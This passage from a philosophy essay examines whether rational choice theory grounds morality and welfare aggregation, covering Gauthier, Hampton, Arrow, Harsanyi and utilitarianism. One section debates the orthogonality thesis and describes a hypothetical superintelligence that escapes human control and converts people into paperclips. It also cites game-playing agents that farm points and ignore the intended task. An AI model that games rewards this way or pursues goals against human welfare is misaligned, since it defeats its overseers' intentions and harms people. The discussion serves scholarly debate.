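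The most important objection for questions about other people's welfare is that Gauthier's theory excludes those who have nothing to offer. The farmer restrains himself because his neighbour can affect whether he gets a payoff of 3 or 1. If the neighbour could neither help nor harm him, the farmer would gain nothing by restraint. Gauthier accepted that his theory leaves out animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities. Many critics concluded that he had not derived morality from rationality. If the council divided its budget on this basis, the clinic's sickest patients would count only to the extent that the commuters expected to benefit from them.

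Gauthier's argument doesn't apply to Caligula either. An emperor with legions rarely has to worry about getting the payoff of 0, and Caligula wouldn't prefer an outcome in which everyone prospers to one in which everyone suffers.

### Hampton and the authority of norms

In *The Authority of Reason* (1998), Jean Hampton argued that anyone who believes in instrumental norms has no good reason to dismiss moral ones, though she didn't try to derive morality from instrumental rationality. Many philosophers doubt that any requirement can bind people whatever they want, because nothing in physics or psychology looks like one. Yet the same philosophers usually accept that people ought to take effective means to their ends.

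Hampton thought this was a double standard. We think the smoker who has decided to quit but keeps buying cigarettes ought to stop buying them, even if he tells us he has no desire to be consistent. So the instrumental norm also seems to bind people regardless of what they want. If that kind of authority is too mysterious to believe in for morality, it should be too mysterious here as well.

One reply compares instrumental norms with logic. Someone who believes that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, but denies that Socrates is mortal, has made a mistake, and few people think we need strange, moral-looking facts to explain it. Perhaps the smoker has made a similar mistake. Hampton's supporters could answer that the authority of logic needs explaining too.

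Hubin gives a different reply to closely related arguments by Korsgaard and Warren Quinn. Quinn imagined someone with a bare disposition to turn on any radio he sees is off. The disposition doesn't seem to give him any reason to turn on radios, and Quinn wondered how desires could create reasons if they are only dispositions like this. Hubin answers that valuing something involves more than a disposition, since people who tend to fall asleep in department meetings don't thereby value sleeping in them.

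Hubin also denies that a reason for the means has to come from a reason for the end. He borrows H. L. A. Hart's idea that a statute is valid if it meets the tests set by a legal system's most basic rule, but the basic rule itself is neither valid nor invalid. People just accept that rule, as they once accepted a metal bar in Paris as the standard for the metre. Similarly, when we say that the smoker has reason to keep out of the tobacconist's, we mean that this serves an end he has, and the end needs no further justification.

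Hubin concedes that, on this reply, calling an action rationally advisable for someone, in his sense, is not telling that person to do it. A perfectly rational budget plan for the executive would be one that serves her values, and that alone would not give the council a reason to adopt it.

If Hampton is right, she has removed an objection to the belief that morality binds everyone, but she hasn't shown that people who follow instrumental norms will also follow moral ones. Caligula would be scrupulously obeying the instrumental norm while flouting a moral norm that has the same authority.

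### Intelligence and final goals

Philosophers who write about artificial intelligence have had much the same argument about machines. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (2012) is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. In his example, a machine far more intelligent than any human wants only to maximise the number of paperclips, and turns all available matter into paperclips, including people. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the thesis assumes an instrumental definition of intelligence, as the ability to achieve goals of any kind.

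Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) object that the argument for an AI catastrophe relies on two different senses of "intelligence". Häggström (2021) sets out their objection in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. The argument has two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon say that the first premise concerns general intelligence, which covers everything people can think about, while the second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence. On their view, a machine that surpassed us at everything would surpass us at ethics too. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, so the machine could surely do the same and recognise that making paperclips doesn't justify mass killing.

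Häggström agrees that the machine could think about the question, but he doubts that this would change its mind. To decide whether to swap paperclips for, say, protecting ecosystems, it needs a standard for comparing goals. While it decides, its goal is still to make paperclips, so it would choose whichever goal leads to more of them. That is usually the goal it already has. Häggström allows for exceptions. If a more powerful machine promised to build and maintain a mountain of paperclips on condition that the first machine took up conservation, the first machine would change its goal to get the paperclips. He concludes that all of this reasoning, including any about ethics, can be instrumental, and that the argument needs only one sense of intelligence.

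The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't simply see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did switch for that reason, its goal must have been to make paperclips until it came across something worthier, not to maximise them. This answer looks too easy, because we can always find some goal that fits whatever a machine did, just as we could find a utility function for the drunk who walks into every lamp post. Häggström admits that his answer is a bit circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of this kind.

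Peter Railton (2020) suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may depend on each other, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, engineers might be unable to remove an AI system's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. In a summary of his own paper, Dung mentions a similar idea from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence of a link between intellect and moral insight, because many of those scientists were Jewish or had Jewish relatives and didn't need unusual insight to oppose Hitler.

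Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not moral reasoning. A superintelligent machine, he says, could be the best in the world at writing ethics papers and still want only paperclips. He concedes that people revise their final goals, but argues that they may not revise their most basic drives, such as the drive for oxygen, and that machines may differ from people anyway. He also cites evidence for the thesis from reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Engineers can train systems to be extremely good at collecting nearly any reward, including pointless ones. For example, some video-game programs circle to collect points and never play the game as its designers intended.

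This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that understanding morality is enough. It is less convincing against Railton, because his hypothesis is about responsiveness, and being responsive to someone's pain may include caring about it. Dung says that to undermine the thesis one would have to show that certain abilities require certain final goals. He leaves it open whether engineers could train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks whatever reward they used. If they couldn't, Railton might be right about the machines people actually build, even if a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible in principle. That is partly an empirical question, and tests of how AI systems handle moral problems bear on it.

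### Knowing what is right and caring about it

The answer may seem to depend on whether moral realists are right that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they are, a sufficiently intelligent agent might discover that cruelty is wrong, just as it might discover a new theorem.

Häggström argues that two further conditions would have to hold for the discovery to change what the agent did. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to find out what the moral truth is, and finding out would have to make it act accordingly. He calls the full set of conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". A superintelligent machine that wants only to win games of Go can accept a proof that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or cause enormous suffering, and still carry on, because what it cares about is winning.

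Moral internalism is the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate, which externalists deny. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% towards externalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so we can't work out how many specialists hold both realism and internalism by multiplying the two figures.

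Even a strong version of internalism gives less reassurance than it seems to. An amoralist might be a professor of moral philosophy who gives all the right answers but feels no inclination to act on them. Internalists can accept that such people exist, but they say the professor isn't making a genuine moral judgement when he calls something wrong, perhaps because he is only reporting what other people call wrong. This view doesn't rule out a machine that says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine's moral judgement wasn't sincere. Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational in some richer sense, and an unusual mind might not meet that condition.

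If the Tall Order held, a highly intelligent agent would act on the true morality, but people might not like the result. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of a form of utilitarianism that counts only pleasure. If that theory were true, a superintelligent machine would have strong moral reasons to rearrange all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

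A town council is unlikely to deal with such a machine, but it could more plausibly deal with an executive like the professor. Dung notes that amoralists might be excellent at giving other people ethical advice, so a council could in theory consult one and still make the decision itself. But someone unmoved by moral considerations has no moral motive to give honest advice, so the councillors would need some other reason to trust it.

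## Can rules of rational choice tell us how to add up people's welfare?

An adviser who cared about everybody in the town would still need a way to combine their interests into one ranking of the options. Four conditions on preferences were enough to give a single person a utility function. Perhaps similar conditions on the town's ranking would determine how to add up its residents' welfare. If so, an expert in rational choice could work out the answer, and we would have good reason to listen.

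### Arrow's theorem

Suppose the town can afford only one of a road, a clinic and a library, and whoever is adding up three residents' welfare knows only how each resident ranks the projects.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Road | Clinic | Library |
| Bob | Clinic | Library | Road |
| Cat | Library | Road | Clinic |

Two of the three residents prefer the road to the clinic, two prefer the clinic to the library, and two prefer the library to the road. Each resident's preferences are consistent, but majority voting gives the town circular preferences like those of the candidate in the dean's office.

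A points system avoids the circle. Each resident gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. If three residents rank the road first, the clinic second and the library last, and two others rank the clinic first, the library second and the road last, the clinic beats the road by 7 points to 6. If those two then come to prefer the road to the library, the road beats the clinic by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about which of those two is better.

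In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that every method has some such defect. He asked for a procedure that turns people's rankings into an overall ranking without circles, and set four further conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* summarises:

- The procedure works whatever consistent rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the overall ranking puts it higher.
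- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- The overall ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

When there are three or more options, no procedure meets all these requirements. Majority voting fails because it can rank the options in a circle, and the points system fails the last condition. A cleverer aggregator would also fail, because the theorem covers every way of combining people's rankings into an overall one, including the executive's own reasoning.

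The aggregator lacks information. If Ann prefers the road to the clinic and Bob prefers the clinic to the road, their rankings are the same whether Bob would die without the clinic or would only have a longer bus ride. The economist Ng wrote in 1982 that specialists in social choice increasingly saw interpersonal comparisons of cardinal utility as inevitable. "Cardinal" means that the sizes of the gaps between the numbers are meaningful, as well as their order. VNM utilities give the gaps for each person separately, but Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, had shown in 1970 that this isn't enough to escape Arrow's result. The aggregator must also be able to compare one person's gaps with another's.

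### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Arrow wanted a procedure that would work for every possible set of preferences. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi instead took one set of people as given and asked what form an acceptable overall ranking could take if it had to rank risky options as well as certain ones.

His aggregation theorem has three premises. The first is that each person's ranking of risky options meets the four conditions for VNM utilities, and the second is that the overall ranking meets them too. The third is that one gamble is better overall than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Economists call this the *ex ante* Pareto principle because it applies before anyone knows how the gamble will turn out. If all three premises hold, we can give each person a positive weight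 such that one option is better overall than another exactly when its weighted sum of people's expected utilities is higher.

Bentham and Mill took it for granted that we should add up people's welfare. Harsanyi seemed to have derived this from what Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, call "two bread-and-butter assumptions of economics".

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with an example involving two people. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so on each person's scale a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6, and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.5. On the overall scale, we give 1 to the outcome in which both get bananas and 0 to the outcome in which both get coconuts. We want to know how good it is overall if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

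Compare two ways of handing out fruit by tossing a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Separately | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Under either arrangement, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. Neither has reason to prefer one arrangement to the other, so by the Pareto principle the arrangements are equally good overall. They therefore have the same expected utility on the overall scale. For the first, this is half the value of "apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob", since two coconuts are worth nothing. For the second, it is half the value of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus half the value of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob". Doubling both sides shows that the value of giving them both something they like is the sum of the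 values of doing so for each of them alone.

We can find those values using the Pareto principle. When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's situation varies, so the overall ranking has to follow hers. She finds an apple exactly as good as a 60% chance of a banana. If a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob has an overall value of 0.7, then an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob has a value of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Similarly, if a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann has a value of 0.3, then a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann has a value of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The apple and the strawberry together are therefore worth 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57.

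None of the premises is about adding up people's welfare. The addition comes from the calculation of expected utility, and the Pareto principle extends it from possible outcomes for one person to actual outcomes for several. (The proof also assumes that we can combine any outcome for Ann with any outcome for Bob. There are versions without this assumption, but their weights may not be unique.) I made up the weights 0.7 and 0.3. The premises imply that such weights exist, but not what they are.

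### Behind a veil

Harsanyi had sketched another argument in 1953. Mongin and Pivato introduce it with the example of a poor person who recommends an income distribution that heavily favours the poor. We can't tell whether he is being fair or looking after himself. If he made the recommendation without knowing his own income, or anything else about himself that might bias him, we would have less reason to suspect him of self-interest.

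Harsanyi's impartial observer has an equal chance of ending up as anyone in society, with that person's tastes and circumstances. The observer obeys expected utility theory. When she imagines being Ann, she ranks Ann's options as Ann does, and likewise for Bob. According to the impartial-observer theorem, she will then rank social arrangements by people's average utility, and Harsanyi thought this was the moral ranking.

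Besides learning what Ann and Bob prefer, the observer has to decide whether she would rather be Ann with a banana or Bob with a banana, and neither Ann's preferences nor Bob's determine the answer. Mongin and Pivato doubt that anyone could put herself so completely in other people's places. Alice can imagine having some of Cleopatra's preferences but presumably not all of them, and if she set aside all her own, it would be unclear who was judging.

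The political philosopher John Rawls also asked what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", but he denied that they should assign probabilities to being one person or another. He thought they should follow maximin, the rule of choosing the arrangement whose worst position is best. Suppose that under one policy nine people have a welfare of 10 and one has 3, while under another all ten have 4. The averages are 9.3 and 4, so an observer who went by average welfare would choose the first policy. Maximin favours the second. (Rawls himself compared the positions of representative members of social classes, not individuals.)

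As a rule for everyday gambles, maximin violates the continuity axiom, and nobody who followed it would cross the street for $10. Rawls recommended it instead for the choice behind the veil of ignorance, which he thought was special because people would be settling the terms of their whole lives without any basis for estimating the odds.

Even if we accept Harsanyi's view of the odds, two rational observers may disagree. Expected utility theory allows one person to be more cautious than another, and a more cautious observer will give up more to avoid the worst positions. Even a very rational executive behind the veil would still be choosing according to her own attitude to risk. Mongin and Pivato report this objection and a similar one about probabilities. If observers form their own estimates of how likely they are to be each person, there will be as many social rankings as there are sets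 of estimates.

### Whose units?

A small example shows the difficulty with the weights. Ann prefers option P to option Q, and Bob prefers Q to P.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 1 | 0.4 |
| Bob's utility | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Bob's utility on a doubled scale | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Sum with Bob's scale doubled | 1.6 | 2.0 |

With the original numbers, P wins by 1.3 to 1.2. If we double Bob's scale, Q wins by 2.0 to 1.6. Both scales describe Bob equally well, because multiplying a VNM scale by a positive number doesn't change the choices it represents. But doubling his scale has the same effect as giving him twice the weight. In this example, Q wins whenever Bob's weight is more than 1.2 times Ann's, and we can't tell from their choices whether it should be.

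The premises permit extremely unequal weights. An aristocrat could satisfy all of them while counting each servant's utility at a thousandth of his own. He and his servants would all be consistent, and he would accept any change that helped somebody and hurt nobody. He would also let a thousand servants each suffer a loss to spare himself a loss only slightly larger than any one of theirs.

Harsanyi saw in 1955 that different observers would arrive at different weights. He later proposed choosing each person's scale so that the weights were equal, but Mongin and Pivato object that no assumption of the theorem justifies this. Harsanyi also compared the weights with probabilities. Someone whose overall ranking meets the premises acts as if she had compared one person's gains with another's, just as someone who bets consistently acts as if she had assigned a probability to each horse. That seems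 right, but the aristocrat also acts as if he had made such comparisons.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights from an extra premise, which they call the Principle of Impartiality. Under this principle, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. An outcome in which Ann is thriving and Bob is struggling is then as good as one in which they change places. The aristocrat would reject this premise. Applying it also requires some way of comparing people's welfare, because we have to know when Ann's level is the same as Bob's.

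### Is the sum a sum of welfare?

Harsanyi concluded that his theorem vindicated utilitarianism. Sen and the economist John Weymark denied this, and their objection applies even if we agree on the weights. A utilitarian adds up welfare, but Harsanyi's theorem concerns VNM utilities, which represent how people rank gambles. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, quote Sen's complaint that the theorem involves "no independent concept of individual utilities" whose sum is social welfare.

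The difference between utility and welfare could matter in practice. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. In one outcome, Ann and Bob each have a welfare of 5. In another, Ann has 10 and Bob has 0. Total welfare is 10 in both, so a utilitarian is indifferent. But total utility is about 4.5 in the first outcome (2.24 each) and 3.2 in the second. Someone who maximises total utility will therefore prefer the equal outcome, as would a prioritarian, who thinks that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Harsanyi's premises allow for both views.

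Weymark added, much as Arrow had, that using these numbers at all is a matter of convenience. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), he objects that VNM theory is about the order of people's preferences, while utilitarianism depends on the size of the gaps between them.

Harsanyi didn't understand what Sen was asking for. He replied that if we evaluate policies by adding up people's VNM utilities, refusing to call these numbers welfare only disguises our utilitarianism. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, agrees that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but thinks the point was weaker than Sen supposed.

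Greaves compares "welfare" with "big". A team is moving cube-shaped packages, and everyone can tell which of two packages is bigger. Then somebody asks whether a package twice as big needs a door twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume, and the ordinary use of "big" doesn't settle which is meant. Greaves suggests that before decision theory, talk of how *much* better off a person was had the same ambiguity. People could often say which life went better, but several incompatible scales fitted everything they said. If so, Harsanyi was free to choose the VNM scale, much as a physicist may specify which of two quantities she means by "mass". Given that choice, the theorem supports a kind of utilitarianism, although Greaves accepts that it is only the weighted kind.

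She also considers filling the gap by counting the smallest differences in happiness between two states, or by measuring whatever happens in the brain when people are happy. She doubts that such scales would match how much a change matters to someone. A person might pass through many more of these small steps between two very happy states than between two miserable ones, even if the two improvements seemed about equally important.

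Greaves offers her conclusion tentatively, and I think Broome's example of the cautious philosopher gives some reason to resist it. Many readers will understand the claim that each hour of work does him the same amount of good even though his VNM utilities don't rise in equal steps. That claim would hardly make sense if amounts of good just were VNM utilities. Greaves can answer that we have unwittingly adopted one of several permissible ways of measuring good, perhaps by counting hours. Who is right may not matter for policy decisions, because people's VNM utilities and the weights determine the ranking of policies, whatever we call the numbers.

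Whichever word we use, Harsanyi's theorem connects our attitude to risk with our attitude to inequality, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out. Suppose everyone has the same utility function. If it is best for each person to be willing to play double or quits with their own welfare at even odds, then it is best overall to maximise total welfare. If it is best for each person to play safe, as in the square-root example, then equal distributions are better. Broome finds double or quits implausible at first sight. Anyone who rejects it but accepts Harsanyi's premises is committed to prioritarianism about welfare.

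Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer Sen without redefining any terms. They begin with a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and they assume that her ranking can be extended to gambles while meeting Harsanyi's premises. By his theorem, some weighted sum of VNM utilities must then rank riskless outcomes the same way total welfare does. The two rankings differed in the square-root example, where the outcomes tied on total welfare but not on the sum of utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that the rankings agree everywhere only if each person's VNM utility is a straight-line function of welfare. Other observers who meet the premises will then be adding up welfare too, though perhaps with unequal weights. The argument is a reply to Sen, not a proof of utilitarianism, because it starts with a coherent utilitarian. Greaves thinks it also assumes a precise measure of welfare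 that we never had.

### One dose, two patients

Some critics object to the premises themselves. Ann and Bob both need a medicine that would help them equally, but there is only one dose. We could give it to Ann or toss a coin for it. If the medicine is worth 1 to whoever gets it, the total is 1 either way, so Harsanyi's theorem (with equal weights) implies that the coin toss is no better than giving the dose to Ann.

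By the independence axiom of expected utility theory, if it is equally good for Ann or Bob to have the medicine, any lottery between the two outcomes is equally good as well. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, thought that this was wrong, because a coin toss gives Bob a fair chance that he lacks if Ann simply gets the medicine. The Pareto principle isn't at fault, since the toss is better for Bob and worse for Ann. Diamond blamed the assumption that the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory.

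Harsanyi asked why people who judge on behalf of society should be exempt from the ordinary standards of rationality. Sen replied that this assumes what is in dispute, which is whether those standards include expected utility theory when judging what is best for a group. Harsanyi also argued that Bob has already had a fair chance, because he might have been born as Ann in the "great lottery of life", so there is no need for a second lottery. Mongin and Pivato mention the counterargument that a lottery over who you are may call for different treatment from a lottery over what you get. Harsanyi's argument could also be used to defend a doctor who always treated her friends first, and few patients would accept that defence.

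A more promising defence describes the outcomes in more detail. "Bob goes without after a fair toss" may be a better outcome than "Bob goes without because nobody considered him". If so, the toss has a higher expected value, and preferring it doesn't violate independence. But as with Allais's gambles, we would need some reason to think that the difference matters. Most people would say it matters because being passed over unfairly is bad, but they would be relying on a view about fairness rather than a rule of rational choice.

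If being treated unfairly makes Bob's own life go worse, the unfairness belongs in his utility, and Harsanyi can count it in the sum. If the unfairness is bad without being bad for anyone, we would have to give up the Pareto principle, because two options could be equally good for everybody even though one was worse overall.

Defenders of expected utility can also ask what Diamond would do after the coin lands. If it lands heads, Ann is due to get the medicine, but another toss would again give Bob a chance. It seems that anyone who thinks a toss is better than giving the medicine to Ann should keep tossing. The natural answer is that Bob has had his chance, and a second toss would be unfair to Ann. A parent with one present and two children would say the same. But this answer makes the value of an outcome depend on what happened earlier, so Diamond's supporters also end up describing outcomes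 in more detail.

### Agreeing before anyone knows the outcome

The *ex ante* Pareto principle looks almost impossible to deny, but one objection is that even when a gamble is better for everyone, the person who loses could complain afterwards. Mongin and Pivato give an example with two policies whose effects depend on the toss of a fair coin. The numbers are amounts of welfare, and we assume at first that Ann and Bob want to maximise their expected welfare.

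| | Heads | Tails | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy M: Ann | 9 | 81 | 45 |
| Policy M: Bob | 81 | 9 | 45 |
| Policy N: Ann | 25 | 64 | 44.5 |
| Policy N: Bob | 64 | 25 | 44.5 |

Both of them expect slightly more from M, so by the *ex ante* Pareto principle M is better. But whichever way the coin lands, M will leave one of them with 9 and the other with 81, while N would leave them with 25 and 64. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of people's welfare will then get 12 for M (3 + 9) and 13 for N (5 + 8). She already knows that she will judge N to have been the better choice, so it seems odd for her to choose M just because the coin hasn't landed yet.

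Supporters of the principle can ask for whose sake she would choose N when Ann and Bob would both ask her for M. I find this a hard case. It arises only because the prioritarian is more worried about inequality between Ann and Bob than either of them is about risk. If Ann and Bob also used the square root, each would assign an expected utility of 6 to M and 6.5 to N, and everyone would agree on N.

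The proof with the fruit depends on the same premise. When the coin toss determined both outcomes together, Ann and Bob always ended up in similar positions. When it determined them separately, one of them always had a coconut while the other had something nicer. Anyone who minds inequality of outcomes may say the first arrangement was better, which would block the proof at its first step.

Another objection is that people sometimes agree only because they are mistaken. Suppose a council is thinking of moving the summer fair to a meadow. Ann, who runs an ice-cream stall, would gain 20 from the move in a dry summer and lose 10 in a wet one. For Bob, who runs a tea tent, the figures are reversed. Ann thinks there is a 60% chance of a dry summer, and Bob thinks there is a 60% chance of a wet one. Both expect to gain 8 (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10), so they agree on the move, but only because they disagree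 about the weather. Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity". If the possible loss were 25 instead of 10, each would still expect a gain, of 2, but together they would be certain to lose 5.

This problem limits Harsanyi's theorem. An overall ranking that follows expected utility theory uses one set of probabilities, but to respect all of Ann's and Bob's shared preferences, it would need to use her probabilities for her gains and his for his. Mongin proved in 1995 that if two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, and agree about at least one pair of options, no overall ranking can both follow expected utility theory and respect all their shared preferences. Harsanyi's theorem therefore applies only where people assign the same probabilities, as they might for a fair coin but seldom would for the effects of a road scheme.

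The economists Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto principle only to gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees about. Even this restricted principle can lead to a bad choice. Suppose a water main has burst, and two engineers initially think there is a 49% chance that the break is in the north of the town, 2% that it is in the centre and 49% that it is in the south. One inspects the south and finds nothing. The other inspects the north and finds nothing. Before they talk, each puts the chance that the break is in the centre at about 4%. Both therefore prefer a repair plan that works everywhere except in the centre, and they agree that it has about a 96% chance of success. But the two inspections together show that the break is in the centre, so the plan will fail.

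In this case, someone who knows more should overrule a unanimous preference. But their extra knowledge is about where the pipe burst, and it would not help them decide how much one household's dry kitchen matters compared with another's.

We could avoid these problems by applying the Pareto principle only to final outcomes, once no uncertainty remains. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse object that there may be no final outcomes in this sense. "Bob gets a job at the clinic" can be treated as an outcome, but a more detailed description would make it a gamble, since the job may turn out well or badly.

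Harsanyi also had an argument that doesn't involve gambles, which he adopted from Marcus Fleming. Its main premise is that if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, how everyone else is doing doesn't affect which outcome is better. If we take a small gain for Ann as a unit, we can ask how large a gain for Bob would be equally good overall, count that as one unit for him, and continue up the scale for everybody. The better outcome is the one with more units. An egalitarian might deny the premise, because whether Bob's gain matters more than Cat's could depend on whether Bob is already far ahead of everyone else. The argument also can't replace moral judgement, since someone has to decide which gain for Bob is as good as the unit for Ann before any units can be counted.

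### Which premises are rational and which are ethical

The three landlords (the benefactor, the egoist and the sadist) all have preferences that meet the four axioms. But if each offered those preferences as an overall ranking of what should happen to landlord and tenant, only the benefactor's would satisfy the Pareto principle, another of Harsanyi's premises. The sadist would see an improvement in a change that harmed the tenant and helped nobody. The egoist would be indifferent to a new boiler that cost him nothing and kept the tenant warm. Neither has reasoned in a way that violates the axioms, so the Pareto principle must be an ethical premise. Harsanyi called it an "individualism postulate", and wanted it to exclude the separate interests of a state or a culture. People who think that a forest or a language has value beyond what it does for anyone will also reject it on ethical grounds.

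The landlord who gives his tenant's welfare a tenth of the weight of his own satisfies both the axioms and the Pareto principle. He violates the Principle of Impartiality, which is also an ethical principle. Harsanyi's assumption that his observer has an equal chance of being anyone is ethical too, if we adopt it because everyone counts equally. Harsanyi also defended it as the right response to ignorance, but the observer is ignorant of who she is only because we have decided that this is the fair way to judge.

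The axioms themselves are the best candidates for requirements of rationality, at least for one person choosing for herself, but it is less clear that they apply to an overall ranking. A council has some reason to avoid circular rankings, since a money pump could make it lose public money in much the same way as the dean's candidate. Completeness is harder to insist on, because if even one reasonable person may be unable to compare every pair of options, a town has no obvious duty to do so. Whether independence holds for the town depends partly on our view of Bob and the coin, which is a question about fairness.

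A decision theorist could still help a council by finding inconsistencies in its plans and calculating the weights that its past decisions imply. She might find that the council had been counting a patient's welfare at a tenth of a commuter's, and the councillors might be horrified to learn this. But she couldn't show from the axioms that this weighting was a mistake.

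## What does utilitarian reasoning require besides maximising?

Suppose the executive is a utilitarian, and the council asks her to divide the £40 million to produce the greatest total welfare. She has forecasts of hours saved and deaths prevented, but neither is an amount of welfare, so she can't yet maximise welfare. Skill at maximising is useful only after somebody has settled what makes a life go well and how to combine the welfare of different people.

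### Pleasure, preferences or a list

The clinic could offer dying patients a painkiller that keeps them comfortable but leaves them too drowsy to read or talk to their families. Whether this improves their welfare depends on what welfare is.

Hedonists, who count only pleasure and pain, will usually favour the drug. Bentham valued a pleasure mainly by how intense it is and how long it lasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a difficulty for this view with a choice between eighty years of a very fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which has only faint pleasures but can last as long as you like. On Bentham's view, the oyster's life is better if it is long enough, and some people accept this. Mill held instead that some kinds of pleasure are better than others, and that to find out which, we should ask people who have experienced both kinds.

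Mill's test relies on judges who have experienced both pleasures, but their preferences may not hold for other people. Plato argued that the philosopher's life is pleasanter than the sensualist's, because the philosopher has tried both kinds of pleasure and prefers his own. Sidgwick replied in *The Methods of Ethics* that the philosopher may simply get less out of sensual pleasures than other people do. An executive who has tried both leisure and hard work can tell the council which she enjoyed more, but not which the town's bus drivers would enjoy more.

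Robert Nozick's experience machine leads many people to reject hedonism altogether. The machine would give you whatever experiences you thought best, such as writing a great novel, and you would never know you were plugged in. Anyone who refuses because she wants to write the novel, not just to experience writing it, seems to care about more than experiences.

Desire theorists say that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants. They would ask the patients whether they would rather be comfortable or awake. Economists came to favour this view partly because people's choices are easier to observe than their feelings. But people can want things that do them no good. In one of Parfit's cases, a drug gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for more every morning, and the supply is free and unlimited. Taking the drug would add thousands of satisfied desires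 to a life without seeming to improve it.

One response is to count only what people would want if they were fully informed. Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers think counting grass is the best life for her, while others think she is wasting her talents.

In *Well-Being Measurement*, Adler and Decancq (2021) defend preference-based measures by appealing to autonomy. If someone prefers one life for himself and a planner scores another higher, she is replacing his judgement about his own life with hers. Adler and Decancq accept, though, that analysts may first need to "launder" preferences to remove inconsistency, misinformation and perhaps sadism. Somebody then has to decide what to remove, and the decision to exclude sadism is a moral judgement.

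According to objective list theories, things like knowledge and friendship make a life better in their own right. The drowsy patients would lose some of both. These theories are often criticised as elitist, because they imply that something can be good for people who neither want it nor enjoy it. A compromise is to count the items on the list only when the person wants or enjoys them. We can't discover by experiment what belongs on the list. The encyclopedia says we have only reflective judgement to go on, but that this is equally true of the rival theories.

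### Who counts, and for how much

The executive also has to decide whose welfare to include. The councillors may be thinking of the town's voters, but the road will also carry commuters from elsewhere, and building it might mean draining a pond where frogs live. Sidgwick thought it arbitrary to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being, and said that Bentham and Mill took the same view.

Utilitarians give equal amounts of welfare equal weight, whoever enjoys them. Mill attributed to Bentham the dictum "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Mill also wrote that a utilitarian must be as impartial between his own happiness and other people's as a benevolent spectator with no stake. Sidgwick thought it self-evident that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's.

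Herbert Spencer objected that utilitarians presuppose an equal right to happiness. Mill answered that they assume only that equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable, whether the same person feels them or different people do. That assumption is still a moral claim, like the Principle of Impartiality.

Giving people's welfare equal weight can still lead to unequal shares. If the clinic has enough painkiller for only one patient, a utilitarian will give it to whoever would benefit most. But equal weight does mean the executive can't count her own time on the road for more than a stranger's. Little in her career has tested this impartiality, since her employers paid her for thirty years to put the owners' interests first.

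### Comparing different people's welfare

To decide who would benefit most from the painkiller, the executive has to compare gains. If she also wants to know who is worse off to begin with, she has to compare levels. Jevons, quoted in Narens and Luce (1983), said he saw no means of comparing the amount of feeling in one mind with the amount in another. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* makes the related point that people's choices don't settle whose preference is stronger.

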